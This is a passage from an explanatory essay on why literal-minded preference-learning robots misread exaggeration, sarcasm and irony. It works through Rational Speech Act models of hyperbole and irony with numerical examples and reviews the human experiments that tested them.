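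The trouble starts when somebody exaggerates about some things and not others. Suppose the robot can either make coffee, which is worth *a* to its owner, or mop up a spill, which is worth more, *b*. If the owner's exaggeration multiplies the value of coffee by *k*, the robot will make the wrong choice whenever

$$a < b < ka$$

Suppose a coffee is worth 2 to someone and a dry floor is worth 10. If they exaggerate the value of the coffee more than fivefold, a robot that takes them literally will get the coffee and leave a spill on the floor. For example, it might take "I would kill for a coffee" to mean that the coffee is worth 1,000.

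A robot that overestimates how strongly someone wants something will also take more risk to get it. Suppose the fastest way to the kitchen carries a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase, and a broken vase is worth −50. The expected loss is 5, which outweighs a coffee worth 2. A robot that estimates the coffee is worth 1,000 would take the fast route even if doing so were certain to break the vase.

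A learner can't avoid these problems by recording only which option people prefer and not how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on such comparisons can always find the language model that a developer would like best. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and another improves the style of two less important answers. The second model wins two comparisons to one, because comparisons don't record that the medical correction matters far more. So strength is worth measuring, but a learner that measures it from people's words will also pick up their exaggerations.

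The effect can be large when a learner combines the wishes of several people. Imagine that an office manager asks ten colleagues how much they would each pay towards a coffee machine. Nine say $20, and the tenth says "a million dollars". Taken literally, the average is

$$\frac{9 \times 20 + 1{,}000{,}000}{10} = \$100{,}018$$

If the tenth colleague would really pay $50, the average is $23 and the ten would pay $230 in total, so a $500 machine isn't worth buying. A literal learner would buy one at any price up to $1,000,180. If the manager only wanted to know whether people would like a machine at all, the exaggeration would make no difference, since everybody said yes.

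The manager could use the median, which is $20 with or without the exaggeration, or throw the answer out. Economists who run surveys of this kind often discard sums that exceed some share of a person's income. But the colleague who said "a million dollars" probably wants the machine more than the others do. If they would really pay $200, the true average is $38, but throwing out their answer gives an average of $20. Capping the answers has a similar drawback. VADER's formula caps the scores that Sumers and colleagues' learner gives remarks at +30, which limits the harm from exaggeration but also makes it hard to tell strong feelings from very strong ones.

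Whitfill and Slocum measure the strength of a preference by asking people how much they would pay to replace a worse answer from a language model with a better one. They then fit rewards to these sums by minimising the squared error, which makes the result as sensitive to extreme answers as an ordinary average. To put people on a common scale, they suggest dividing each person's sums by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the sums vary. This works for someone who inflates every answer by the same factor. But if someone gives nine sincere answers of $20 and one exaggerated answer of $1 million, the standard deviation is about $300,000, so the exaggerated answer becomes 3.3 and each sincere answer shrinks to 0.00007, which is almost no preference at all. Whitfill and Slocum found few extreme values in their own data, which came from five paid labelers typing numbers into boxes.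 People chatting to a household robot would probably be less careful.

### Ruling out the truth

The learner of Sumers and colleagues can always recover from a false remark, however slowly, because its bell curve never gives any value a probability of exactly zero. A strict literal listener uses only likelihoods of one and zero, so a single sarcastic remark can permanently rule out the truth. Suppose an owner who hates having the window open, at −2, watches the rain come in and says, "I like the window open." The listener then treats only +1 and +2 as possible.

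Once the listener has taken a sarcastic remark literally, sincere remarks can make matters worse. If the owner says "I don't love the window open", which is true of every value except +2, only +1 is left. The listener is now certain that its owner mildly likes the window open, although the latest remark was true. If the owner says "I dislike the window open" instead, no value fits both that and the sarcastic remark. Every product in Bayes's rule is zero, so the listener has to divide zero by zero. A programmer could tell it to skip any remark that causes this, but it would then keep the sarcastic remark and skip the sincere one, because the sarcastic one came first.

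Taking exaggeration literally can also rule out the truth. When a strictly literal listener hears that somebody paid a million dollars for a coffee, it gives every other price a probability of zero. It must then conclude that they paid a million dollars, even if it had thought the chance was one in a billion. Knowing what coffee usually costs doesn't help this listener. In the models that Scontras and colleagues describe, that knowledge leads to a nonliteral interpretation only when another listener reasons about why the speaker chose those words.

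Replacing the zeros with small numbers stops the learner from ruling out the true meaning. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a model of figurative language, uses 0.001 for meanings that don't fit the words. With that number in the window example, the sarcastic remark reduces the probability that the owner dislikes the open window from 30 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. One sincere "I dislike the window open" brings it back to 50 per cent, and a second brings it to 99.9 per cent. Each sincere remark cancels one sarcastic remark, so an owner who complains about the window sarcastically more often than sincerely will still convince the robot that they like it open.

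## How can a listener recover the meaning of an exaggeration?

A friend who complains "My new kettle cost ten thousand dollars" almost certainly paid less than that, and probably thinks the price was too high. To work this out, a listener has to consider why the friend chose those words, as well as whether they are true. Rational Speech Act (RSA) models express this reasoning mathematically. The simplest RSA model can't interpret exaggeration, but *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) showed that it can with two additions.

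### The basic model

The basic model has three layers. At the bottom is the same literal listener as before, with *L*₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ *T*(*u*, *w*) *P*(*w*).

In the middle is a speaker who knows the truth, *w*, and wants the literal listener to believe it:

$$S_1(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(w \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

Here *C*(*u*) is a penalty on the utterance, which is higher for long or unusual words, and α is how reliably the speaker picks the best option, like β in Jeon and colleagues' formula. If α is 1 and the penalty is always zero, the speaker chooses each utterance with probability proportional to *L*₀(*w* | *u*), the probability that the literal listener would assign to the truth after hearing it.

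At the top is the pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes's rule to the speaker's choice:

$$L_1(w \mid u) \propto P(w)\,S_1(u \mid w)$$

The literal listener's likelihood is either one or zero, but the pragmatic listener's is the probability that a speaker who meant *w* would have said *u* rather than something else.

This makes a difference even when everybody is sincere. When the owner said "I like the window open", the literal listener gave a probability of 0.67 to a value of +1 and 0.33 to +2. Suppose the owner could also have said "I love the window open", which is true only of +2. "Love" would make the literal listener certain of +2, while "like" would give +2 a probability of only a third, so an owner at +2 says "love" three times as often as "like". An owner at +1 can only say "like". The likelihood of "like" is therefore 1 for +1 and 0.25 for +2. Multiplying by the priors, 0.2 and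 0.1, gives 0.2 and 0.025, which normalize to probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11. The pragmatic listener gives +2 a lower probability than the literal listener did because an owner who loved having the window open would probably have said "love".

### Why the basic model stays literal

The pragmatic listener can choose among the meanings that the literal listener allows, but it can't add to them. *(RSA)^2* gives a short proof. Suppose the words are false of some meaning, so that *T*(*u*, *w*) = 0. Then, for any α above zero,

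$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto 0 \times P(w) = 0$$

$$S_1(u \mid w) \propto L_0(w \mid u)^{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha C(u)} = 0$$

$$L_1(w \mid u) \propto P(w) \times 0 = 0$$

The proof assumes that the speaker could have said something true instead, since otherwise the middle line divides zero by zero. Adding more layers of speakers and listeners doesn't help, because each layer multiplies by the zero from the layer below. Background knowledge doesn't help either, so the basic pragmatic listener misreads a sarcastic "I like the window open" with as much certainty as the literal listener.

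Scontras and colleagues connect this failure to Grice's maxims by showing that the speaker's formula is a product of three factors. These reward truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to the maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The truth factor is one or zero whatever the value of α, so the basic speaker never breaks the maxim of Quality. A listener who expects such a speaker can't make sense of someone who openly breaks the maxim.

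### Adding feelings and goals

Kao and colleagues first make the meaning a pair. In their experiments, *s* is the price of an item and *a* is the buyer's affect, or feeling about the price: 1 if the buyer thinks it was too expensive and 0 if not. The sentence "It cost 10,000 dollars" is only about *s*, but the literal listener knows how people tend to feel about prices and fills in the rest:

$$L_0(s, a \mid u) = \begin{cases} P_A(a \mid s) & \text{if } s = u \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

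The second addition is a communicative goal, *g*, which picks out the part of the meaning that the speaker wants to convey. It can be the price, the feeling or both. The speaker's formula becomes

$$S_1(u \mid s, a, g) \propto e^{-C(u)} \sum_{m \in M_g(s,a)} L_0(m \mid u)$$

Here *M*<sub>g</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the set of meanings *m*, each a price and a feeling, that match the true one on the part that matters to the speaker. So the speaker adds up the literal listener's belief in every meaning that gets this part right, and ignores mistakes about the rest. Somebody who wants to complain about a $50 kettle can now say "10,000 dollars", because the literal listener will still understand how the speaker feels, despite getting the price wrong.

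The pragmatic listener doesn't know which goal the speaker has, so it considers all of them:

$$L_1(s, a \mid u) \propto \sum_{g} P_S(s)\,P_A(a \mid s)\,P_G(g)\,S_1(u \mid s, a, g)$$

*P*<sub>S</sub> is what the listener knows about prices, and *P*<sub>G</sub> is the probability of each goal, which Kao and colleagues set equal.

The model must include the speaker's goals as well as their feelings. A speaker who always wanted to convey the price would never say "10,000" about a $50 kettle, however strongly they felt, and the proof above would still apply.

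### A kettle, step by step

In a small version of the model with invented numbers, a kettle can cost $50, $500 or $10,000. The speaker can name any of these prices, and naming a price takes no effort. The speaker is equally likely to want to convey the price or the feeling.

| Price | Prior | Chance that the buyer finds it too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| $500 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
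| $10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Before anybody speaks, the probability that the buyer finds the kettle too expensive is

$$0.80 \times 0.10 + 0.19 \times 0.60 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.20$$

The literal listener takes any price it hears as the true price. After hearing "50", it assigns a 10 per cent probability that the buyer minds the price. That probability rises to 60 per cent for "500" and 99 per cent for "10,000".

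A speaker who wants to convey the price always states the true one, because any other would give the truth a probability of zero. A speaker who wants to convey that the kettle was too expensive chooses among the three prices in the proportions 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99, which add up to 1.69. The probability of saying "10,000" is therefore

$$\frac{0.99}{1.69} \approx 0.586$$

A speaker who wants to convey that the kettle was not too expensive uses the proportions 0.90, 0.40 and 0.01, which add up to 1.31. This speaker says "10,000" with a probability of only 0.01 / 1.31, or about 0.008.

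The pragmatic listener hears "10,000" and considers six combinations of price and feeling. For each one, it averages the probability of "10,000" over the two goals. For a $50 kettle and a buyer who minds, the average is (0 + 0.586) / 2 = 0.293. For a $10,000 kettle and a buyer who minds, it is (1 + 0.586) / 2 = 0.793.

| Price | Too expensive? | Prior | Probability of "10,000" | Product | Posterior |
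|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Yes | 0.0800 | 0.293 | 0.0234 | 0.346 |
| $50 | No | 0.7200 | 0.004 | 0.0027 | 0.041 |
| $500 | Yes | 0.1140 | 0.293 | 0.0334 | 0.493 |
| $500 | No | 0.0760 | 0.004 | 0.0003 | 0.004 |
| $10,000 | Yes | 0.0099 | 0.793 | 0.0079 | 0.116 |
| $10,000 | No | 0.0001 | 0.504 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Adding the rows for each price gives probabilities of about 12 per cent for $10,000, 50 per cent for $500 and 39 per cent for $50. Adding the three "Yes" rows gives a probability of about 95 per cent that the buyer finds the kettle too expensive, up from 20 per cent.

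*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes a listener who imagines two possible speakers, one reporting the price and one expressing a feeling about it. The first would say "10,000" only if the kettle really cost that much, which is very unlikely, so the listener concludes that the speaker is probably the second. In the example, the probability that the speaker wants to convey a feeling rises from 50 to 93 per cent.

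The listener also learns about the price from the exaggeration. At first $50 was by far the most likely price, but $500 is now more likely, because somebody who paid $500 is more likely to be annoyed. Nouwen's ordering for hyperbole puts the truth between the expected number and the stated one, and this calculation gives a probability to each possibility in between.

How much the listener discounts the number depends on the item. Suppose the speaker is talking about a watch, with priors of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 and the same chances of finding each price too expensive. The listener now gives $10,000 a probability of 65 per cent, because plenty of watches cost that much.

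The speaker in this example can only name prices, but in real life they could just say "It was too expensive". Adding that sentence as an option barely changes the results. The probability of $10,000 rises from 12 to about 15 per cent, and the probability that the speaker minds falls from 95 to 93 per cent. But the plain sentence would be slightly better for the speaker, because it conveys the feeling with certainty instead of 99 per cent. The model therefore explains how people understand an exaggeration better than it explains why anyone would choose one over a plain complaint. The equations do not include emphasis or humour, two of the reasons people give for exaggerating.

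### Tests on people

Kao and colleagues tested the full model on electric kettles, watches and laptops, which have different price ranges. They used ten possible prices, in pairs from $50 and $51 up to $10,000 and $10,001. To measure background knowledge, they asked 30 people how likely somebody was to buy each item at each price, and another 30 how likely the buyer was to think the item was too expensive at that price.

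*Inferring the Question-Under-Discussion*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports how people judged kettle prices. They gave a probability of about 81 per cent to a price of $50 or $51, 11 per cent to $500 or $501, and 2 per cent to $10,000 or $10,001. They put the chance of finding the kettle too expensive at 32 per cent for $50 or $51, 79 per cent for $500 or $501, and 99 per cent for $10,000 or $10,001.

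In the main experiment, 120 people read short scenes in which a friend asks a buyer whether an item was expensive, and the buyer answers with a price, such as "It cost 1,000 dollars." The participants rated how likely each possible price was to be the true one. The less plausible the stated price was for the item, the more likely they were to treat it as an exaggeration. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings was 0.968, where 1 would be a perfect match.

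That impressive figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. Some of the cases were probably easy, such as a kettle said to cost $50. Kao and colleagues also adjusted the predictions, because people avoid the ends of a rating scale. They say they multiplied each probability by 0.25 and rescaled the results to add up to one, which would change nothing. But they call this a "power-law transformation", so 0.25 was presumably an exponent. In that case, if the model gave one price 16 times the probability of another, the adjustment would reduce that ratio to two. The model correctly predicted which prices people would favour, but before the adjustment its probabilities were much more extreme than people's ratings.

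A good match on prices also can't show that people reason about feelings. *(RSA)^2* presents a rival model that includes no feelings, only four ways to use a number: literal, exaggerated, understated and rounded. On the same data, its predictions differed from people's ratings by 0.0438 on average, compared with 0.0436 for the model of Kao and colleagues.

Their second experiment is better evidence about feelings and more relevant to learning preferences. They told 160 people what an item had really cost and what the buyer had said, and asked how likely the buyer was to think it was too expensive. For the same true price, people thought a buyer who had exaggerated was more likely to think so. So listeners learn something from the exaggeration that they could not have learned from the price alone.

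The correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers was 0.775 this time. Some of the variation in people's answers was noise. When Kao and colleagues split the participants into two halves, the halves' average answers had a correlation of 0.833. After the standard correction for halving a sample, the reliability of the full averages is about 0.91. The model accounts for 0.775², or 60 per cent, of the variation in the answers, which is about two thirds of the variation that isn't noise.

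Kao and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed.

| Simpler model | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The speaker always wants to convey the exact price | It takes "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars" literally, although it knows how people feel about prices |
| The speaker wants to convey the price, either exactly or roughly | It interprets the same sentence as either $1,000 or $1,001 |
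| All prices are equally likely beforehand | It doesn't match how often people infer exaggeration for different items |
| Feelings don't depend on the price | It doesn't find more annoyance in exaggerations than in literal statements |
| Round and exact numbers cost the same | It doesn't treat round numbers as less precise |

The first and third failures matter most for preference learning. A learner needs to allow for different goals and have realistic expectations about the world. After hearing the exaggeration, a robot that knew nothing about kettle prices, and gave the three in the worked example equal prior probability, would put the probability that the kettle cost $10,000 at 79 per cent.

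All of these tests compare the model with listeners, and none checks whether the buyers really minded the price, because the buyers were fictional. Goodman and Frank acknowledge that most work on RSA models is about listeners, and that listeners' assumptions about speakers may be optimistic. The results are therefore good evidence that the model interprets exaggeration roughly as people do, but weaker evidence that it identifies what speakers want. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) uses the same human ratings to judge language models, so it also compares them with listeners.

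### Round numbers

The last row of the table concerns pragmatic halo, people's tendency to take round numbers loosely and other numbers exactly. In Pyro's programming tutorial *Understanding Hyperbole using RSA*, the example is that "It cost fifty dollars" could easily describe a price of $51, but "fifty-one dollars" doesn't describe a price of $50.

To explain this, Kao and colleagues let the speaker aim to convey either the exact price or the price to the nearest ten dollars, and assumed that numbers like 51 take more effort to say than numbers like 50. If a kettle cost $51 and the speaker wants to convey only the rough price, either number will do, so the speaker usually picks the easier one. With the effort values that best fitted the halo effect, 1 for round numbers and 3.4 for others, this speaker says "fifty" about 11 times (e^2.4) as often as "fifty-one". The listener can then infer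 that a speaker who makes the effort to say "fifty-one" probably means exactly $51.

The same reasoning applies to amounts people say they would pay. If one colleague offers $20 towards an office coffee machine and another offers $23, the second figure is probably more exact. A learner could allow for this by assuming more noise in round answers. Sumers and colleagues' learner uses the same noise variance for every remark.

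### What this means for preferences

Suppose a shopping robot hears its owner say that the last kettle cost ten thousand dollars. If the robot takes this literally, it may conclude that its owner is prepared to spend $10,000 on a kettle, and look for another at around that price. With the model of Kao and colleagues, it would conclude that the owner paid much less but still thought the price was too high, and would like a cheaper kettle next time.

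The listener can also infer the attitude more reliably than the price. In the worked example, the listener's average estimate of the price after hearing "10,000" is about $1,430, nearly three times the most likely price, because a 12 per cent chance of $10,000 adds more than $1,100. If the prior probability of a $10,000 kettle falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the difference is added to the prior probability of a $500 kettle, the average estimate drops to about $320, but the probability that the owner finds the kettle too expensive stays at 95 per cent.

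This is a practical problem, because people asked to rate unlikely prices may give them too much probability. The measured priors imply that one electric kettle in fifty costs $10,000 or more, which hardly anybody believes. Kjellerstrand's *Hyperbole (Church, forestdb) in Racket/Gamble* runs a version of the model with these priors and slightly different weights on the goals. After hearing "10,000", its listener gives a probability of about 27 per cent to a true price of $10,000 or $10,001, and about 95 per cent to the buyer finding the kettle too expensive. A robot that chose its actions by average value would still be heavily influenced by the exaggeration, even if it judged the number to be probably false.

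The model only partly solves the problem of "I would kill for a coffee". A robot could use it to infer that its owner wants coffee more than usual, but not how much more, because in the version that Kao and colleagues tested, a feeling is either present or absent. The model's 95 per cent is the probability that the buyer minds at all, so it doesn't distinguish a mildly annoyed buyer from a furious one. Kao and colleagues chose two values for simplicity. A designer could use more, but would then have to measure how strongly people tend to feel in each situation.

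*(RSA)^2* criticises models of this kind for needing such work in every new setting. Ratings of kettle prices don't help a listener interpret remarks about coffee, open windows or broken cups, and a speaker may have motives other than expressing a feeling, such as getting somebody's attention. The criticism is fair, but the rival model's list of four strategies has a drawback for preference learning. It lets a listener recover the price but not whether the buyer minded, which is what the shopping robot most needs to learn.

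The model of Kao and colleagues assumes that speakers are honest about their feelings, just as a literal listener assumes that the stated number is true. Its speaker may give a false price, but any feeling they try to convey is one they really have. If someone exaggerates to feign desperation for the last coffee, the model will correctly reject the literal meaning but wrongly infer that the speaker is desperate.

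This version of the model also cannot correctly interpret "It cost ten thousand dollars" from a buyer delighted with a bargain, because the only feeling it lets a speaker express is that the price was too high. According to Pyro's tutorial, the model can be extended to irony by representing both whether a feeling is positive or negative and how strong it is.

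## How can a listener recover a meaning opposite to the words?

Two friends look out at a cloudless sky and one says, "The weather is terrible!" The other will probably take this as a joke about how good the weather is. Kao and Goodman extended the kettle model to irony by giving speakers a wider range of feelings and changing almost nothing else.

### Why pleasure and displeasure are not enough

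The obvious extension is to add valence, which is whether the speaker feels pleased or displeased. Kao and Goodman first tried this in simulations with five possible states of the weather: terrible, bad, neutral, good and amazing. When the weather looked bad, their simulated listener took "The weather is terrible" to mean that it was merely bad, which is how people understand an exaggeration. When the weather looked amazing, the listener still took the sentence literally and concluded that the weather was terrible.

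The listener fails because, in these models, speakers make a false remark only if it still conveys something true. Someone who calls bad weather "terrible" exaggerates but conveys real displeasure. But someone who says "terrible" while enjoying the sunshine misleads a literal listener about both the weather and the feeling. If those are the only two things a speaker might want to convey, a happy speaker has no reason to say "terrible".

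Psychologists also describe feelings by their arousal, meaning how worked up the person is. Anger has negative valence and high arousal, while contentment has positive valence and low arousal. "Terrible" and "amazing" have opposite valences, but people associate both with high arousal. So a speaker who is thrilled by the sunshine and mainly wants to show that they feel strongly can use either word.

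In the full model, a speaker wants to convey the weather *s*, the valence *v* or the arousal *a*. The speaker's formula is the one for prices without the penalty on longer utterances:

$$S_1(u \mid s, v, a, g) \propto \Big(\sum_{m \in M_g(s,v,a)} L_0(m \mid u)\Big)^{\lambda}$$

Each meaning *m* is now a combination of weather, valence and arousal. The exponent λ does the same job as α in the basic model, and is 1 in the example below.

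### A sunny day, step by step

An example with three kinds of weather and invented numbers shows how arousal makes irony possible. The prior is what the listener believes after looking out of the window but before the speaker says anything.

| Weather | Prior | Chance of positive valence | Chance of high arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| OK | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Amazing | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

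The speaker can call the weather "terrible", "ok" or "amazing". They want to convey the weather itself with probability 0.3, valence with probability 0.3, or arousal with probability 0.4. For simplicity, valence and arousal are independent once the weather is known.

A speaker who wants to convey the weather always uses the true word. A speaker who wants to convey pleasure chooses among the three words in the proportions 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. These add up to 1.5, so this speaker says "terrible" with probability 0.05 / 1.5, or about 0.033. A speaker who wants to convey displeasure says it with probability 0.95 / 1.5, or about 0.633.

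For high arousal, the proportions are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. A speaker who wants to convey high arousal therefore says "terrible" with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474, and says "amazing" equally often. For low arousal, the proportions are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, so the probability of "terrible" is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091.

The pragmatic listener then works out how likely somebody is to say "terrible" in each kind of weather. In amazing weather, 95 per cent of speakers are pleased and 90 per cent are highly aroused, so the averages for the valence and arousal goals are

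$$0.95 \times 0.033 + 0.05 \times 0.633 \approx 0.063$$

$$0.9 \times 0.474 + 0.1 \times 0.091 \approx 0.435$$

Weighting these by the goals gives 0.3 × 0.063 + 0.4 × 0.435, or about 0.193. The weather goal adds nothing, because a speaker with that goal would have said "amazing".

| Weather | Prior | Probability of "terrible" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.02 | 0.655 | 0.0131 | 0.07 |
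| OK | 0.18 | 0.152 | 0.0273 | 0.14 |
| Amazing | 0.80 | 0.193 | 0.1545 | 0.79 |

After hearing "The weather is terrible", the listener assigns a 79 per cent probability to the weather being amazing and a 75 per cent probability to the speaker being pleased.

Without the arousal goal, and with the other two goals equally likely, the same calculation gives amazing weather a probability of only 35.5 per cent. The probability that the speaker is pleased drops to 21 per cent. This listener concludes that the speaker is complaining about weather that is probably fine.

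Hawkins (2026) introduced Linglib, a library of linguistic theories written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each proof, and used it to check the same contrast. Linglib's version of Kao and Goodman's model has five kinds of weather and somewhat different priors. In pleasant weather, the model's listener concludes that a speaker who says "terrible" is probably pleased, but removing the arousal goal reverses that conclusion. In awful weather, the listener takes "terrible" literally.

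In the full model, "terrible" only lowers the listener's belief in amazing weather from 80 to 79 per cent, but it raises the probability that the speaker is highly aroused from 76 to 86 per cent. Kao and Goodman considered the objection that the listener is ignoring the remark, and pointed out that the listener doesn't treat "The weather is ok" as a joke, even with the same priors. In the three-weather example, that sentence raises the probability of ok weather from 18 to 50 per cent.

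The numbers are symmetrical, so they also apply to a robot that has just broken a cup. If the robot is 80 per cent sure that it did a terrible job and the owner says "Amazing job", it ends up 79 per cent sure that the job was terrible and 75 per cent sure that the owner is displeased. A literal listener would be 95 per cent sure that the owner was pleased. The model therefore prevents a serious mistake, but the robot learns very little about which outcome its owner prefers. It was already 85 per cent sure of the owner's displeasure before the owner spoke. Plain criticism would have raised that to 95 per cent, but the sarcasm lowers it to 75 per cent.

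### Tests on people

Kao and Goodman tested the model with nine photographs of the weather, three sunny, three cloudy and three rainy or snowy. The first experiment measured the background knowledge the model needs. Forty-nine people imagined somebody called Ann looking out at each view. They judged how she would rate the weather on a five-point scale from terrible to amazing, and how likely she was to feel each of seven emotions, including excitement, contentment and anger.

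The researchers then looked for the underlying dimensions along which the emotion ratings varied most. The first corresponded to valence and accounted for 69 per cent of the variation. The second corresponded to arousal and accounted for 14 per cent.

In the second experiment, 59 people saw the same photographs, but now Ann was looking out with a friend and described the weather as terrible, bad, ok, good or amazing. Participants rated how likely the remark was to be ironic, then judged what Ann really thought of the weather and how she felt. With one of the sunny photographs, "terrible" got an average irony rating of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people most often concluded that Ann thought the weather was amazing. With one of the bad-weather photographs, the same word got 0.15, and people most often concluded that she thought the weather was merely bad.

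The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgments across the 45 combinations of photograph and word. The last row gives an estimate of the highest correlation a model could reach, given the noise in people's answers.

| Model | Weather | Valence | Arousal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Ignores the words and uses only the photograph | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
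| Reasons about valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Reasons about valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Highest correlation the noise allows | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Much of the predictive accuracy came from the photographs. A listener that saw only the photographs and never heard Ann speak would have predicted people's judgments far better than one that took her literally. It would even have predicted her valence better than the listener that reasoned about valence alone, presumably because that listener kept mistaking jokes for complaints.

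Adding arousal hardly improves the model's predictions about the weather, but it raises the correlation for valence from 0.79 to 0.96, as high as the noise in the data allows. This is the most useful improvement for preference learning, because the learner usually needs to know whether a feeling is positive or negative. The model is less accurate about arousal itself, which is how strongly people thought Ann felt.

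Kao and Goodman fitted three parameters, λ and two of the three goal probabilities, to the results of the second experiment. The third probability follows because the three sum to 1. The best fit had λ at 1 and goal probabilities of 0.3 for the weather, 0.3 for valence and 0.4 for arousal, the same probabilities as in the sunny-day example. With only three parameters, overfitting is a small worry. But the model's interpretation depends heavily on the weight on arousal. If that weight falls to 0.1 in the sunny-day example, with the rest split equally between the other two goals, the probability of amazing weather drops to 56 per cent and the probability that the speaker is pleased drops to 46 per cent. People talking to a robot about its work may want to show strong feeling more or less often than people talking about the weather, so a designer would have to measure this weight again.

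The experiment may also have made irony easier to spot than in ordinary life. Participants rated every remark for irony before interpreting it, which probably encouraged them to look for nonliteral meanings.

Kao and Goodman admit that their model doesn't capture the ideas behind the echo and pretence theories. Their speaker isn't echoing a forecast that turned out wrong or pretending to be somebody who hates sunshine. In *Verbal Irony, Pretense, and the Common Ground*, Bergen (2019) proposed an RSA model that does include pretence.

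People find ironic praise (negative words that mean something good, as in the sunny-day remark) harder to understand than ironic criticism (positive words that mean something bad). The echo theory predicts this difference, but the arousal mechanism doesn't. In *Context and working memory capacity affect the processing of written irony*, an eye-tracking study of Chinese readers, ironic praise took longer to read than ironic criticism, especially when the context supported it only weakly. The model treats the two kinds of irony alike whenever its numbers are symmetrical, so it could be overconfident when interpreting friendly insults.

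### Do ironic speakers feel strongly?

In the model, speakers use irony to show strong feeling. People's own accounts partly support this. *That was clever of you! Perspectives and verbal irony* (Pfeifer, Mehl and Lai, 2024) reports that in Roberts and Kreuz's study, 94 per cent of the respondents who considered irony gave reasons to do with expressing negative emotion.

Listeners, however, seem to find ironic speakers calmer than literal ones. In *The Comprehension of Irony in High and Low Emotional Contexts*, people read about someone commenting ironically or literally on a negative event. They judged the ironic speakers to be in a less negative and less aroused state, whether the event was very upsetting or only mildly so.

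The model's predictions point in the same direction, although this result looks like a problem for it. In awful weather, with the sunny-day numbers reversed, the listener assigns displeasure a probability of 75 per cent after an ironic "amazing" and 95 per cent after a sincere "terrible". For high arousal, the figures are 86 and 89 per cent. The model does predict that an ironic speaker is more worked up than someone who hasn't spoken, but the experiment compared ironic speakers only with literal ones.

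The agreement may still be partly accidental. When the model's listener finds an ironic speaker less negative, it is less sure that the speaker is displeased. The people in the experiment may instead have been quite sure that the speaker was mildly displeased. Like the kettle model, this one can't separate doubt about a feeling from a mild feeling. A preference learner needs to, because a robot should ask a question when it is unsure of the feeling but could make a small correction when the feeling is mild.

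How harsh an ironic remark sounds also depends on how serious the problem is. Pfeifer and colleagues describe experiments by Ivanko and Pexman in which someone was either a few minutes or a few hours late. Readers found irony more polite than literal criticism in the mild cases and more mocking in the serious ones. If the same holds for household robots, "Great job" could soften a complaint about a late coffee but sharpen one about a broken heirloom, so a learner could not apply the same correction to all sarcastic remarks.

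### Modelling how people speak instead of why

Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, argue that a listener shouldn't have to know why a speaker is being ironic. In one example, John, a teacher, tells the principal that a new pupil who did badly in the entrance exam is "really sharp". John may be frustrated, amused or checking whether the principal is paying attention, or he may always talk this way about pupils. The principal can understand him without knowing which of these is true. In a shorter account of the same work, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues say that the affect model ties nonliteral meaning too closely to feelings.

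Their model replaces the speaker's goal with a rhetorical strategy *r*, such as literal, ironic or hyperbolic. Each strategy has a function *f*<sub>r</sub>(*c*, *s*, *u*), which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how well the words *u* fit the meaning *s* in a scene *c*. For the literal strategy, this is just the ones and zeros of the literal listener. For irony, "The weather is amazing" gets a 1 for terrible weather and a 0 for amazing weather. The rest is the usual chain of listener, speaker and listener, carried out separately for each strategy:

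$$L_0(s \mid c, u, r) \propto f_r(c, s, u)\,P(s \mid c)$$

$$S_1(u \mid s, c, r) \propto L_0(s \mid c, u, r)^{\alpha}\,P(u \mid c)$$

$$L_1(s \mid c, u, r) \propto S_1(u \mid s, c, r)\,P(s \mid c)$$

*P*(*u* | *c*) is how likely people are to say those words in that scene, and it does the work of the cost penalty in the earlier models. The listener doesn't know the strategy, so the last step averages over all of them:

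$$L_1(s \mid c, u) = \sum_{r} L_1(s \mid c, u, r)\,P(r \mid c, u)$$

This avoids the zero probabilities that keep the basic model literal, because a meaning that is impossible under the literal strategy can be likely under the ironic one. However, the model needs *P*(*r* | *c*, *u*), the probability that someone saying these words in this scene is being ironic, which is a large part of what the listener is trying to work out.

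In the sunny-day example, "The weather is terrible" can only mean terrible weather under the literal strategy, and it can only mean amazing weather under a simple ironic strategy. The probability of amazing weather therefore equals the probability of irony that the designer supplies, regardless of the prior for amazing weather. If the designer enters 0.90, the average rating that people gave "terrible" with one of the sunny photographs, the answer is 90 per cent.

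The listener could instead infer the strategy from the weather, as it does in Linglib's version of *(RSA)²*. That version treats irony and sincerity as equally likely before anybody speaks. Amazing weather then gets a probability of 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.02), or about 98 per cent. Linglib describes its version as equivalent to the original, but the original formula would give 50 per cent if it were supplied with a probability of one half for each strategy.

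Linglib includes a proof that its listener prefers the ironic meaning exactly when the prior favours the opposite of what the words say. A household robot that followed this rule would have trouble accepting good news. If it thought there was a 60 per cent chance that it had done a job badly and a 40 per cent chance that it had done it well, it would take every "Great job" as sarcasm. Assuming that irony is rarer would help. If only 8 per cent of remarks were ironic, as in Gibbs's recordings of friends, the probability of sarcasm would be

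$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.6}{0.08 \times 0.6 + 0.92 \times 0.4} \approx 0.12$$
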